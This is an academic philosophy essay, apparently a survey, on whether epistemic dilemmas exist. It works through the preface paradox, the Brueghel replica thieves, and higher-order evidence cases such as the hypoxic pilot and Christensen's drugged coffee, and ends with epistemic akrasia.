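Another option is to say that only credences are subject to strict requirements. Bayesians hold that a rational person's credences obey the laws of probability, which is called probabilistic coherence. The author can satisfy this requirement by having a credence of 0.999 in each claim and 0.993 that there is an error. If she treats the claims as independent, coherence requires the second credence given the first. Her evidence supports exactly the credences that coherence requires, so she has no dilemma.

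This approach also gives a precise account of reasoning from many premises. The author doesn't have to decide whether to accept the conclusion of an argument with 5,000 premises, because she can work out how probable it is. But people rarely reason like this. Siscoe reports Staffel's view that outright belief is useful because it lets people simplify their reasoning by ignoring small chances of error. A historian writing her next book can't keep track of a separate probability for everything she learned while writing the last one.

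Littlejohn gives another reason to think that credences can't play every role that beliefs do. Suppose your aunt writes to you that she saw Uncle Vic attack a prison guard. If you trust her, you can reasonably blame Vic. Now suppose you know only that Vic was one of 1,000 prisoners in the yard and that all but one of them joined in the attack. You should be 99.9 per cent confident that Vic took part, perhaps more confident than the letter would make you, but it doesn't seem reasonable to blame him on this basis. Blame seems to depend on a state that involves more than a high credence, and Littlejohn's question about consistency is about that state. Someone who says that only credences are subject to strict requirements can admit that this state exists, but then has to explain why it isn't subject to them too.

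Easwaran instead questions what credences are and whether anyone's confidence is precise enough to have an exact value, so he treats beliefs as the real attitudes and probabilities as a mathematical way of summarising them. The preface's author may be inconsistent regardless, because the accuracy argument works whether the probabilities describe her state of mind or are only a tool for assessing her beliefs.

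Replacing belief with credence also leaves some conflicts between evidence and coherence. The laws of probability require complete confidence in every logical truth. Smithies points out that an expert could tell you that some logical truth is false, which seems to be evidence against it. You couldn't lower your confidence without becoming incoherent. If the mathematician's theorem is a logical truth, the laws require her to be certain of it, whatever her colleagues say.

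## False beliefs that the evidence supports

The writer of the preface knows that at least one of her beliefs is false, but can't tell which. More often, people don't realize they are mistaken, because all their evidence supports the false belief. The replica mug is one example. Hughes also gives a more elaborate one, based on a true story.

A small-town church in northern Italy owns *The Crucifixion*, a painting by Pieter Brueghel the Younger. After a tip-off that thieves plan to steal it, the police replace it with an identical-looking replica and hide a camera in the church. The original is in a vault at the Uffizi. One night in March, after weeks of planning, the thieves disable the alarm, break in through the apse door and take the replica from its frame. They celebrate at their boss's house, believing they have the Brueghel and expecting the government to pay a large ransom for it.

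The thieves falsely believe that they have a painting by Brueghel, and it would be irrational for them not to believe this. So the norm that people ought to be rational requires the belief, but the norm that people ought to believe only what they know forbids it. A norm of believing only what is true also forbids it. The knowledge and truth norms are both factive, meaning that a false belief always violates them. Anyone who accepts the knowledge norm is also committed to the truth norm, since nobody can know something false.

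According to Hughes, most epistemologists deny that the knowledge norm is binding, because people can't always tell what it requires and because we would praise the thieves for believing what their evidence supports. But Hughes thinks that if we give up factive norms, including the requirement to believe only truths, we can't explain why it is clearly irrational to believe what you know to be false.

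Williamson gives a biological reason to think that something is wrong with every false belief. A thirsty animal that believes there is a pool of water by some trees will go there, but it will be able to drink only if the belief is true. He suggests that beliefs have the function of supplying truths to act on, as hearts have the function of pumping blood. A false belief can't do this, so it is defective even if it is useful. But a belief can be defective without breaking a requirement, and many anti-dilemmists accept that false beliefs are defective while denying that they break one.

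### Truth as an aim

One way to do this is to say that belief aims at truth or knowledge. The thieves have then missed the aim without violating any requirement. Mona Simion, Christoph Kelp and Harmen Ghijsen developed a version of this view in 2016. They distinguish evaluative norms, which say what makes something good of its kind, from prescriptive norms, which tell people what to do. For example, the norm that a good knife is sharp is evaluative, while a speed limit is a prescriptive norm whose function is to discourage dangerous driving. On their view, a good belief is one that amounts to knowledge, but the prescriptive norm is to be rational, because encouraging rationality leads to more good beliefs. The thieves therefore have a bad belief, but they formed it as they should.

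Hughes replies that an evaluative norm usually comes with a prescriptive one, because people ought to meet a standard when they can. A good summer's day is sunny, but nobody can make it sunny, so nobody ought to. Someone who makes a knife, however, ought to make a sharp one, and hospital staff ought to keep the hospital clean. By the same reasoning, anyone who forms a belief ought to form one that amounts to knowledge.

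It isn't clear that the thieves have the relevant power. A knife-maker can test the blade and sharpen it again, but nothing the thieves can see would show that the painting is a replica. They could avoid a false belief by having no opinion about the painting, but a knife-maker could also avoid blunt knives by making none. A doctor seems a closer comparison. A good diagnosis is a correct one, but if every test points to the wrong disease, it is far from obvious that she shouldn't have diagnosed it. Whether she did something wrong is the same question as whether the thieves did, so Hughes's principle doesn't settle it.

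Hughes's other objections are more damaging to this version of the view. Simion, Kelp and Ghijsen count rationality as a requirement because demanding it changes how people behave. Hughes imagines a community so stubborn that criticism never changes what its members believe, and argues that they would still be required to be rational. He also thinks that, because being rational is hard, the same reasoning could equally support treating rationality as the ideal and anti-bias training as the requirement. These objections show that social function is a poor test of what is required, but evidentialists don't rely on that test.

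Hughes also asks what the point of rationality would be if there were nothing wrong with believing what one doesn't know. In his view, a rational belief comes from a way of thinking that normally produces knowledge. He argues that a requirement to believe only what one knows explains this connection and gives people a reason to be rational, though he admits that the evaluative norm appears to explain both too. He seems right to admit this. Because a doctor aims to cure her patients, she ought to choose the treatment with the best prospects, but it doesn't follow that she has done something wrong whenever a patient dies.

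As further evidence, he notes that people often criticise each other for believing things they don't know. But "you don't know that" is normally a complaint about someone's grounds. A police officer who told the thieves about the replica would be correcting their belief without criticising how they formed it.

### Excusing the thieves

Other philosophers keep the knowledge norm as a requirement and deny that there is a separate requirement to be rational. Littlejohn's *A Plea for Epistemic Excuses* starts from J. L. Austin's distinction between justifying an action and excusing it. We justify an action by showing that the person had sufficient reason to do it, and we excuse it by admitting that they didn't but arguing that it would be unfair to blame them. A driver who speeds to get a dying passenger to hospital has a justification, whereas one who speeds because the speedometer has just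 failed may have only an excuse. On this view, the thieves have broken the knowledge norm, but their misleading evidence excuses them.

But the thieves seem to have done well, not just avoided blame. Stewart Cohen gave the best-known version of this thought in 1984. Suppose an evil demon has secretly made our perception, memory and reasoning unreliable. Everything would seem to us just as it does now, and we would have the same reasons for our beliefs. Cohen thought it clear that those beliefs could still be justified.

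Littlejohn has the same favourable reaction to people whom the demon deceives. He denies that this reaction shows whether their beliefs comply with the norms, because we would react the same way to someone who broke a norm with a good excuse. He thinks we need arguments about such things as the aim of belief and what makes it valuable to find out what the norms are. This is a fair point about Cohen's argument, but if our reaction fits both a justified belief and an excusable one, it doesn't show that the thieves have only an excuse either.

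Jessica Brown reports the complaint that a deceived person's belief deserves more credit than an excuse gives it. *A justification for excuses* replies that the belief does have a positive quality, but that this quality is part of what makes breaking the norm excusable. That is plausible for the thieves, since one who had relied on a horoscope to decide that the painting was genuine would have had no such excuse.

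Hughes agrees that the thieves have an excuse, but he objects with the case of a gang member who suspends judgment on whether they have a Brueghel, although he has no reason to suspect a fake. If the knowledge norm is the only requirement, this thief has done nothing wrong, because he has no belief that falls short of knowledge. But his thinking has clearly gone wrong.

Defenders of excuses can say that he did the right thing but still deserves blame, like a man who tries to poison his friend and gives him medicine by mistake. It is harder to say what he is to blame for. If his fault is being cautious without reason, it seems he ought not to be cautious without reason, and that sounds like a requirement to be rational.

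They could answer that the fault lies in his general habits of mind. Williamson compares a thinker to a communication system. An undamaged system may deliver pure noise when lightning strikes, just as good habits of mind can produce false beliefs in unfavourable conditions. The cautious thief is like a system that never receives signals, which avoids garbled ones but isn't working well. This explains what is wrong with him without assuming that he is required to hold the belief about the Brueghel.

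However, Williamson doesn't use the comparison to argue that there are no dilemmas. He thinks a belief is fully justified only if it is knowledge, but he also says that a case can count as an epistemic dilemma when a person has to think badly in general to get a particular belief right. Someone can therefore accept the distinction between justifications and excuses and still think that epistemic dilemmas exist.

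Hughes has been on both sides of this dispute. In *No Excuses*, Hughes (2017) used cases of people with misleading evidence to argue against the knowledge norm, and claimed that its defenders could not rescue it by appealing to excuses. He now lists that paper among those that rely explicitly on the impossibility of dilemmas. But he already says in a footnote to *Dilemmic Epistemology*, which a journal accepted in November 2017, that he thinks the knowledge norm is genuine, and in later papers he treats its conflicts with rationality as dilemmas.

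### Deriving one norm from the other

A third answer keeps both norms but makes one of them more basic. Williamson uses an example to show how this could work. Suppose you should water the plants if and only if they need it. You can only go by your evidence, so this primary norm gives rise to derivative ones, such as the norm that you should water them if you have good evidence that they need it. When your evidence is misleading, you can't comply with both. The thieves are in a similar position if the norm of rationality derives from the knowledge norm.

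In *Epistemic Oughts and Epistemic Dilemmas*, Simion uses the case of George, who keeps his promise only because his watch is fast, to argue that a primary norm takes precedence over one derived from it. On this view, the gang ought not to believe that they have a Brueghel, and the cautious thief, like George, gets the important thing right by luck. The advice not to believe is odd, because the others could follow it only by ignoring what they have every reason to believe.

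Williamson accepts that the primary norm explains the derivative one, but he thinks violations of each matter in their own right. For example, if plants need water and you don't water them, they will go without it whatever your evidence was. But if you have good evidence that they need water and are too lazy to water them, you have failed in some way, even if they turn out not to need it.

The derivative norm also can't simply replace the primary one, though someone might suggest this if they think we can only ask the thieves to follow their evidence. Williamson argues that we would then have to replace the derivative norm with a norm about evidence of what one's evidence is, and so on without end. An anti-dilemmist could stop the regress if people could always tell what their evidence supports, which Williamson denies. If he is right, the derivation explains why there are two norms but doesn't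 remove either of them.

Hughes rejects any ranking of the two norms, because he thinks a false belief and a bad habit of mind are too different to weigh against each other. He also does not think the thieves may choose which norm to follow, since neither seems optional.

The claim that the failures are so different creates a problem for Hughes. Suppose a student uses the right method on an exam question but gets the wrong answer because of a misprint in the table of figures. Her teacher can record a success and a failure without concluding that the student faced conflicting demands. Likewise, if one norm applies to what the thieves believe and the other to how they think, perhaps the two norms don't conflict.

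### Different senses of "ought"

On the fourth answer, which develops this thought, "ought" has a different meaning in each norm. A man of six foot three is tall for a philosopher but not for a professional basketball player, and the law may allow you to buy a house in Hampstead that you can't afford. Neither is a contradiction. Similarly, in the sense of "ought" connected with rationality, the thieves ought to believe that they have a Brueghel, and in the sense connected with knowledge, they ought not to. The derivations from deontic logic then produce no contradiction, because they work only if "ought" has the same meaning throughout. Hughes associates this view with Littlejohn, though he isn't sure whether Littlejohn means it as an alternative to dilemmas or as a way of describing them.

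Richard Feldman also divides "ought", separating what people epistemically ought to believe from what they practically ought to believe. He thinks the question of what they ought to believe all things considered has no answer. His distinction fits the cases of bribes and threats, but not the case of the thieves, where both norms are epistemic.

Alex Worsnip distinguishes two norms within epistemology. As Christensen explains it, rationality requires only that a person's beliefs cohere with each other, and a separate norm requires people to believe what their evidence supports. Christensen objects that a man with a paranoid delusion that giant lizards run the world could then be perfectly rational, as long as he also believed that his evidence supported this. Worsnip's view doesn't separate the two norms in the Brueghel case, because the thieves' belief both coheres with their other beliefs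 and fits their evidence. The belief is false, so explaining the case requires a further sense of "ought" for truth or knowledge.

Hughes thinks that separating the senses of "ought" does not remove the conflict. He imagines a game in which players must wear a hat on Mondays and must not wear one on even-numbered dates. On Monday the 2nd, you ought to wear a hat according to one rule and ought not to according to the other. Labelling the two "oughts" differently does not stop you from breaking a rule. Similarly, nobody would tell Sartre's student that he has no dilemma because in the family sense he ought to stay and in the patriotic sense he ought to go.

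The game shows that labels alone don't remove a conflict. But its two rules belong to a single game, so a player who breaks either one fails at it. By contrast, when someone offers you money to suspend judgment, you can refuse and lose nothing epistemically. The thieves' situation is like the game only if knowledge and rationality are parts of one enterprise.

Hughes thinks both norms are epistemic, because he uses "epistemic" for everything involved in getting an accurate picture of the world. He acknowledges that some philosophers use the word only for what a person's evidence supports, and regards this difference as verbal. In his broader sense, the thieves fall short epistemically whatever they believe. Distinguishing senses of "ought" preserves the logic of obligation but gives the thieves no attitude that satisfies both norms. An anti-dilemmist who says the thieves have done everything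 required of them must still deny that knowledge is a requirement.

### Errors that nobody could detect

Christensen accepts that there are epistemic dilemmas but sets aside cases of false beliefs that the evidence supports. Christensen compares them to the case of a nurse who has excellent evidence that he is giving a patient medicine, when someone has undetectably swapped it for poison. His act has a terrible result but doesn't reflect badly on him, and people don't usually think of such cases as moral dilemmas. Similarly, someone who believes a falsehood on excellent evidence may violate an external norm, but this doesn't indicate a flaw in her thinking. Christensen is interested in standards that describe how a well-functioning thinker behaves, such as respecting logical relations between claims.

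Hughes finds it unnatural to accept the dilemmas that Christensen accepts but reject those in which the evidence supports a false belief. In Christensen's dilemmas, people have misleading evidence about whether they have reasoned well. Like people whose evidence supports a false belief, they can't tell what some norm requires of them, would be irrational to comply with it, and deserve praise for what they do. So someone who accepts Christensen's dilemmas can't use any of these points to dismiss the knowledge norm. Hughes allows that there might be some other reason to treat the two kinds of case differently, but says it isn't clear what that reason could be.

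Christensen's remarks about well-functioning thinkers suggest an argument that false beliefs supported by the evidence can be rational. A perfect reasoner with ordinary human evidence would never make a mistake in logic but would still have some false beliefs. For example, if she had been at the boss's house that night, she would have believed that the gang had a Brueghel. An error that even a perfect reasoner would make is not a failure of rationality, whatever else may be wrong with it.

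The Brueghel case therefore gives no reason to think that rational requirements conflict with each other, since the thieves satisfy them all by believing what they do. At most, it shows a conflict between rationality and a requirement to have only true beliefs or only knowledge. Hughes's arguments make it difficult to deny that the thieves break one of these two requirements if both exist, but they don't show that truth and knowledge are more than aims. An anti-dilemmist who claims only that rationality never makes incompatible demands can accept everything Hughes says about the thieves.

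## Evidence that one's own reasoning is impaired

The thieves with the replica reasoned well from misleading evidence about a painting. People can also have misleading evidence about their own reasoning. Whiting observes in *Recent Work on Higher-Order Evidence* that some mistakes come from incomplete information and others from what people do with the information they have. Epistemologists call evidence about how well you have handled your information "higher-order evidence" and evidence about the subject itself "first-order evidence". Knoks's Holmes gets higher-order evidence when he learns that Moriarty drugged his tea, and the mathematician gets it when her colleagues reject her proof.

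Such cases threaten even the limited claim that rationality never makes incompatible demands, because the two requirements that seem to conflict are both requirements of rationality. Philosophers still debate whether these cases are dilemmas. Schmidt and Grajner's 2026 collection opens with Andy Mueller's "Does Higher-Order Evidence Provide Evidence for Epistemic Dilemmas?" and includes Grajner's chapter on higher-order evidence and intellectual self-trust.

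### The pilot and the drugged coffee

In *The Epistemic Function of Higher-Order Evidence*, Smithies describes a pilot flying alone over Arizona who wonders whether to make a detour to the Grand Canyon. She knows how far her plane can fly on a full tank, how much fuel is left and how long each part of the journey is. Suppose a full tank lasts for 1,200 kilometres, the tank is five-eighths full, and the two parts of the journey are 290 and 410 kilometres. She works out in her head that she can fly 750 kilometres and needs to fly 700, so she decides to go.

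Moments later, she notices that her control panel indicates a danger of hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that impairs people's thinking without their noticing. Pilots have died because of decisions made in this state. In fact, a faulty barometer gave a false reading and her thinking is fine, but she has no way of knowing this.

Suppose that, given the reading, there is a 50 per cent chance that she is impaired. Suppose also that pilots get this kind of question right 95 per cent of the time when they are unimpaired and 30 per cent of the time when they are impaired. Her expected reliability is then

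(0.5 × 0.95) + (0.5 × 0.30) = 0.625.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* describes Roger White's rule that your confidence in a conclusion should equal the reliability you would have expected of yourself beforehand. By this rule, she should be 62.5 per cent confident that she has enough fuel, far too little to bet her life on. Yet the fuel gauge and the distances haven't changed, and since 750 is more than 700, they still show that she has enough.

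In *Higher-Order Evidence*, Christensen (2010) imagines volunteering for an experiment on a drug that ruins people's ability to solve logic puzzles. Eighty per cent of people are susceptible, and they almost always get the answers wrong while feeling normal. He watches videos of them insisting on obvious absurdities. He drinks a coffee while reading the consent form, and then the experimenters give him a practice question. It states that all bulls are fierce and that Ferdinand is not a fierce bull, and asks what must be true of Ferdinand. Christensen correctly answers that Ferdinand is not a bull and may or may not be fierce. The experimenters then tell him that the drug was in the coffee.

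He may be one of the 20 per cent who are immune, in which case his reasoning was flawless. But he thinks his confidence should still drop dramatically, and under White's rule it would be about 20 per cent. He asks whether it would be reasonable to bet heavily on his answer, and whether he could write a prescription without having it checked if the question had been about the right dose for a critically ill patient.

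The same reaction seems right when very little is at stake, which suggests that these tests show more than a need to be careful when a lot is. Suppose two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic divide a restaurant bill, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. Christensen thinks the one who got $43 should become about equally confident in the two answers, even if hers is correct.

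Applied to the pilot, the argument for a conflict in the *Stanford Encyclopedia* goes roughly like this:

1. The pilot's first-order evidence entails that she has enough fuel.
2. The warning adds to her evidence and takes nothing away, so her total evidence still entails this.
3. Rationality requires people to believe what their evidence entails.
4. So she is required to believe that she has enough fuel.
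5. Because of the warning, she is required to suspend judgment.
6. So she violates a requirement of rationality whatever she believes.

Premise 3 is too strong if, as Nelson argues, nobody has to believe everything their evidence supports. Perhaps the pilot could skip the detour, stop thinking about the fuel and break no requirement. But as long as she is considering the question, a weaker premise is enough for the conflict, namely that any attitude she takes must fit her evidence. The conflict also arises for credences. If she is 98 per cent confident that all her figures are right, she violates the laws of probability by being only 62.5 per cent confident of something the figures entail.

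### Suspending judgment

An anti-dilemmist can deny that the pilot's evidence still supports the belief after the warning. Smithies attributes this view to Richard Feldman, who treats higher-order evidence as a defeater. On this view, the pilot's total evidence favours suspending judgment, and she meets every requirement by doing so. Feldman similarly argues in *Evidentialism, higher-order evidence, and disagreement* (2009) that puzzles about disagreement give us no reason to abandon evidentialism.

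In *Epistemic Oughts and Epistemic Dilemmas*, Simion gives the same answer for Anna, a logic student who is certain that a sentence is a tautology (true in every possible situation). Her professor tells her that someone slipped her a drug, and that people it affects get such questions right only half the time. Neither of them knows that the drug is actually a placebo. Simion concludes that Anna should suspend judgment, because the warning partly undercuts her evidence and leaves equal support for the sentence and its negation. Anna faces no dilemma if this is ordinary defeat.

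But Smithies argues that the hypoxia warning can't be an ordinary defeater. A wall that looks red is probably red, but if you learn that a red lamp is shining on it, its appearance no longer makes this probable, since a white wall would look red too. Smithies thinks any defeater must lower the probability of the conclusion in some such way, and the warning doesn't. The pilot's figures entail that she has enough fuel, and adding a premise to a valid argument can't make it invalid. The warning doesn't cast doubt on the figures either, because hypoxia in this example doesn't affect her ability to read the dials. Anna's case is even clearer, since nothing she learns could make a tautology only 50 per cent likely.

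So if the warning is a defeater, the pilot is permitted to violate logic. She can be almost certain of her figures and unsure of something that follows from them without being at fault. She has done the calculation and may still see exactly how it goes, so she hasn't just overlooked a remote consequence.

The problem also arises outside logic. Christensen imagines serving on a jury with overwhelming evidence that a man called Jocko is a murderer, including a video in which he seems to brag about the crime. If the jurors learn that Jocko has an identical twin who fits all the evidence equally well, they should all lose confidence. If Christensen learns instead that someone has given him a drug that distorts his judgment of explanations, he should lose confidence too. But another juror, who knows about this and hasn't taken the drug, has no reason to change her mind. An evidentialist can say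 that their evidence differs, because only Christensen's includes "I was drugged". Christensen doesn't object to this description, but he thinks it shows how unusual higher-order evidence is, since the drug has nothing to do with who committed the murder.

The evidentialist's best reply may come from Feldman and Conee, who argue that people don't have to believe all the consequences of what they know because ordinary evidence doesn't make it evident that all of them follow. Perhaps, after the warning, it is no longer evident to the pilot that her conclusion follows. If so, suspending judgment fits her evidence, and the laws of probability describe an ideal reasoner rather than what is required of her. Smithies thinks this would obscure what is special about deduction, which is that it preserves the full strength of the support for the premises. That is a real drawback, but an evidentialist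 who already ties evidence to what a person can appreciate may be willing to accept it.

Sophie Horowitz also defends suspending judgment, but she gives up evidentialism to do so. As Christensen describes her position, the pilot's evidence supports high confidence, but rationality depends on the pilot's perspective, which leaves out some of that evidence. He objects that this doesn't explain what is still wrong with the pilot's beliefs, and notes that Horowitz herself suggests that people like the pilot may violate a requirement to reason well.

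Thomas Kelly worries instead that ignoring one's first-order evidence would make it too easy to be rational. Suppose a second pilot gets her sums wrong, luckily concludes that she has enough fuel, and then sees the same warning. If both pilots should set their calculations aside and be 62.5 per cent confident, the warning seems to erase the second pilot's mistake. According to the *Stanford Encyclopedia*, Christensen answers that the second pilot has responded well to part of her evidence, but that someone who got every step right is still more rational.

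### Holding firm

Other anti-dilemmists reject premise 5. According to Smithies, Maria Lasonen-Aarnio holds that a pilot who sticks to her belief still knows that she has enough fuel. Her belief is as safe from error as before, and it responds to the gauge and the distances in the same way. But it is unreasonable because it shows a general tendency to ignore warnings, which would mislead her in the many cases where the warnings are accurate. According to Simion, Williamson takes a similar view of the mathematician, and both rank knowledge above avoiding bad dispositions.

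Lasonen-Aarnio also doubts that defeat of this kind can be part of a coherent system of rules. Suppose the rule is to trust your arithmetic unless you have evidence that you are impaired. You could then get evidence that you have misapplied this rule, which would call for another exception, and so on. A single rule that gave the right response to every situation would need no exceptions, but Lasonen-Aarnio thinks it would be too complicated for anyone to grasp. It would also have to be immune to doubts about one's reasoning, and if one rule can be immune, it isn't clear why the original rule about arithmetic can't be.

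The main drawback of holding firm is that it permits people to ignore warnings, however strong. The pilot might remember many earlier flights on which hypoxia made her get simple sums badly wrong while she felt perfectly clear-headed. On this view, even those memories wouldn't affect how confident she should be about the fuel.

It also seems to allow her to reason her way out of the warning. If she may assume that her answer is right, she can use it as evidence that she isn't impaired. With the figures above, her confidence that she is unimpaired would rise from 50 per cent to 0.475/0.625, or 76 per cent. Similarly, Christensen could be almost certain that he is immune to the drug, because susceptible people hardly ever get the right answer. But the videos might well show susceptible people making the same argument. The argument relies on the reasoning he has been given grounds to distrust,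 although it isn't circular in the usual sense, since none of its premises presupposes that he is immune.

Smithies adds that knowing something normally entitles a person to act on it. But if the pilot sets off for the Grand Canyon despite the warning, her family could justly be angry with her for being reckless. Lasonen-Aarnio accepts that people who hold firm in such cases are open to criticism, and traces the fault to their dispositions. This avoids a dilemma if there is no epistemic requirement against having such dispositions. If there is one, the pilot breaks it by holding firm, even if knowledge is more important. She would then be in the kind of situation that Williamson himself is willing to call an epistemic dilemma, since she can get this belief right only by thinking badly in general.

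Those who think she should keep her conclusion also disagree about whether she should still believe that her evidence supports it. If she should doubt this, she ends up with an akratic combination of attitudes, believing the conclusion while doubting that her evidence supports it. If she should keep believing it, the reason may be that mistakes about what rationality requires are never rational, as some philosophers think.

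### Christensen's conflicting ideals

Christensen combines these two positions, holding that the most rational response can still fall short. The pilot should lose confidence, but she then falls short of the ideal of respecting logic, because she has to "bracket" her calculation, or set it aside, even though it is still a conclusive reason for her answer. Some irrationality is therefore unavoidable, though staying confident would be worse.

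Christensen argues that even a reasoner who never made mistakes would have to heed such warnings. If she got strong evidence that someone had drugged her, it would be irrational for her to disregard it merely because she was in fact perfect. She would have to lower her confidence, and she would then be worse off in one respect, because her beliefs would no longer match logical relations that she fully understood.

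He also describes a scientist waiting for an experimental result. On Sunday, she knows that a certain result would strongly support her hypothesis, even if someone put a drug that distorts judgments about explanations in her coffee on Monday morning. So she thinks that if she gets both the result and the drug, her hypothesis is very likely true. But if she learns on Monday that both have happened, she shouldn't be confident in the hypothesis. She can therefore foresee on Sunday that the attitude she ought to take in that case will give the result too little weight.

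Ordinary undercutting doesn't have this effect. If she considers on Sunday that a power surge might make her instrument inaccurate, she can already see that the result would provide little evidence in that case.

The example is good evidence that the drug leaves the support for the hypothesis intact, but it doesn't show that the scientist violates a requirement by losing confidence. On Monday, unlike on Sunday, she has reason to distrust her judgment. Someone whose best thermometer breaks can also foresee that her next temperature estimate will be less accurate, but she does nothing wrong by making it.

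Christensen thinks such conflicts are to be expected. People can get evidence about how reliable their thinking is, and some of it is bound to be misleading. Rationality requires them both to take such evidence seriously and to have reasoned well in the first place. Smithies finds it puzzling that rationality could ever require someone not to believe what her evidence supports. Others accept that there is a conflict but describe it differently. Nick Leonard thinks it is indeterminate which principle the pilot should follow, and Knoks treats the principles as ideals that can give way to each other.

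### Standards for ideal and limited thinkers

Some philosophers try to keep both of Christensen's ideals by assigning them to different standards. DiPaolo (2019), in *Second best epistemology*, distinguishes norms of perfection, which describe how people ought to behave to be perfect, from norms of compensation, which describe how imperfect people ought to make up for their flaws. He argues that the norm of taking your own fallibility into account is a norm of compensation. An ordinary pilot should allow for the chance that she has miscalculated, whereas a perfect pilot would believe whatever her figures entailed.

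This avoids a dilemma if norms of perfection aren't requirements for people who are not perfect. The pilot can then suspend judgment without fault, and what Christensen sees as leftover irrationality is only her falling short of an ideal. But his example of the perfect reasoner is a problem for this proposal, because she has no imperfections to make up for, and yet it seems she shouldn't ignore strong evidence that someone has drugged her.

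The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz also points out that DiPaolo shows how we can say that people should believe what their evidence supports in one sense and should not in another, but that this gives those who doubt the second claim no reason to accept it. Someone who favours holding firm could say that people should simply accept the risk of having reasoned badly. Schwarz is inclined to think that we should compensate for that risk, but he would like to see an argument for doing so.

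Miriam Schoenfield's proposal handles the case of the perfect reasoner better, because it applies to anyone who rationally believes that she is imperfect. As the *Stanford Encyclopedia* explains it, Schoenfield distinguishes the best plan to follow from the best plan to make. If you usually run late and have to leave the house at 10:30, the best plan to follow would be to leave at 10:30, but the best plan to make may be to leave at 10:00.

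The best plan for the pilot to follow is to be certain of whatever her figures entail. But if she makes this plan, she will be certain of whatever answer she reaches, which has only a 62.5 per cent chance of being right. We can compare plans by their inaccuracy, measured as the square of the difference between her confidence in an answer and its truth value, which is 1 if the answer is true and 0 if it is false.

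| Plan | Expected inaccuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Be certain of the correct answer, if she follows the plan perfectly | 0 |
| Be certain of the correct answer, if she is only as reliable as expected | 0.375 |
| Be 62.5% confident in whatever answer she reaches | 0.234 |

So a concern for accuracy could explain both why it would be good to believe what the figures entail and why she should be less confident after the warning.

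Horowitz objects that many useful plans have nothing to do with rationality. Eating a sandwich before a difficult calculation might improve your accuracy, but you aren't irrational if you skip it. She also points out that the best plan to make could vary from person to person. A pilot who panics whenever she admits to doubt might do better by planning never to doubt herself, and Schoenfield's distinction would then imply that she should ignore the warning.

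Smithies has also distinguished ideal from non-ideal rationality, and Christensen makes two general objections to such proposals. The first is that if one of the standards takes no account of the warning, then in one sense it is perfectly rational for the pilot to be certain that she has enough fuel. The second is that whatever she believes, she will still fail to meet a standard that good thinkers normally meet.

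The latter objection assumes that both standards are requirements for her. If only the standard for limited thinkers is a requirement, she can suspend judgment without fault, as Feldman would say, and the ideal standard explains why something still seems to be missing. A defender of this view must then explain why respecting logic, which looks like a requirement in ordinary cases, becomes only an ideal when a warning light comes on.

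### Having support and believing because of it

Paul Silva and Smithies think the problem lies in how the pilot would hold her belief. You have propositional justification for a claim if your evidence supports it, whether or not you believe it. Your belief is doxastically justified if you also base it on that evidence in the right way. Suppose two jurors hear the same overwhelming evidence that a defendant is guilty. One believes he is guilty because of the evidence, and the other because he dislikes the defendant's accent. Both have propositional justification, but only the first juror's belief is doxastically justified.

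Silva argues that the pilot still has propositional justification for believing she has enough fuel, but that she can't hold this belief in a justified way. It would be irrational for her to act on the belief, which suggests that she doesn't know she has enough fuel. Silva thinks the best explanation for why she doesn't know this is that she lacks doxastic justification.

Smithies argues that to base a belief properly on your evidence, you must be disposed to respond to changes in what the evidence supports. He imagines believing that moderate drinking of red wine is healthy, on evidence that is somewhat mixed but strong enough to justify the belief. But he would go on believing it whatever new studies found. His belief would be true and supported by evidence, but it would not be knowledge. Similarly, a pilot who ignores the hypoxia warning would presumably also ignore a co-pilot who pointed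 out a real mistake in her arithmetic.

It follows that a pilot who holds firm when she sees the warning never knew that she had enough fuel, so the warning doesn't make her lose that knowledge. A pilot who would heed the warning knows at first that she has enough fuel, and she loses this knowledge by giving up her belief. It is odd that two pilots who do the same calculation equally well should differ in what they know because of how they would react to a warning light, especially if it never comes on.

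Smithies also has to say that the pilot's evidence supports the strange conclusion that she probably reasoned badly but was lucky enough to reach an answer her evidence supports. He compares her to a mother who knows there is good evidence that her son is innocent but suspects that she believes it out of wishful thinking. The mother can coherently think that this is still the right thing to believe. But the comparison isn't very close, because the mother can know that the evidence is good without relying on her wishes, whereas the pilot has only her suspect arithmetic to show her that the figures support her answer. Christensen similarly objects that he can't see how it could be rational to be fully confident of something solely because of reasoning that one thinks is unreliable.

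Even if Smithies is right, the distinction doesn't obviously give the pilot a permissible attitude. If she believes she has enough fuel, she doesn't hold the belief properly, and if she suspends judgment, her evidence doesn't support her attitude. Smithies accepts that people can be in this position. If a drug has actually destroyed someone's reasoning, they may be unable to form any justified attitude, even though their evidence always supports some attitude.

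But he doesn't think this makes the requirements inconsistent. An ideally rational pilot would be perfectly sensitive to what her evidence supported, so she could keep her belief after a misleading warning without being disposed to keep it when she had made a mistake. No human being could meet every requirement, though it is logically possible to do so. A human pilot is therefore more like the people who can't avoid both of the faults involved in stereotyping than like the owner of the replica mug. Anti-dilemmists can accept this result if they deny only that requirements can be logically impossible to meet together, but not if they think that people must always be able to avoid fault.

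## Believing something while believing one should not

If the pilot keeps her conclusion after the hypoxia warning, she may believe both that she has enough fuel and that her evidence doesn't support believing this. Philosophers call this epistemic akrasia, after the Greek word for weakness of will. A smoker who lights a cigarette while judging that he shouldn't shows practical akrasia. The epistemic kind sounds at least as bad when stated, as in "The vicar did it, but I shouldn't believe that he did."

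Worsnip (2018), in *The Conflict of Evidence and Coherence*, argues that evidence can support such a combination all the same. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Your total evidence can support a claim and also support believing that your total evidence does not support it.
2. Rationality requires you to have the attitudes that your total evidence supports.
3. Rationality requires you not to believe a claim while believing that your evidence does not support it.
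4. So rationality sometimes makes demands that you cannot meet together.

Premise 2 is a substantive requirement and premise 3 is a structural one. People often meet one kind without the other, but Worsnip claims that sometimes they cannot meet both at once. As in the pilot case, the conflict arises only for someone who is considering the question, and here she must also have a view about what her evidence supports.

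The main example in Worsnip's *Evidence-Coherence Conflicts Revisited* is the reverse of the pilot's case. After a murder, Miss Marple, a detective famous for assessing evidence well, searches a mansion with her great-niece Mabel. They find nothing that points to anyone in particular, but Miss Marple makes a rare mistake and tells Mabel that the clues support believing that the vicar did it. Worsnip thinks that in some versions of this story, Mabel's evidence supports both suspending judgment about the vicar and believing that her evidence shows his guilt. If she follows her evidence on both questions, she will think that she ought to believe the vicar did it, but she won't believe it. A coherence requirement like premise 3 rules this out too.

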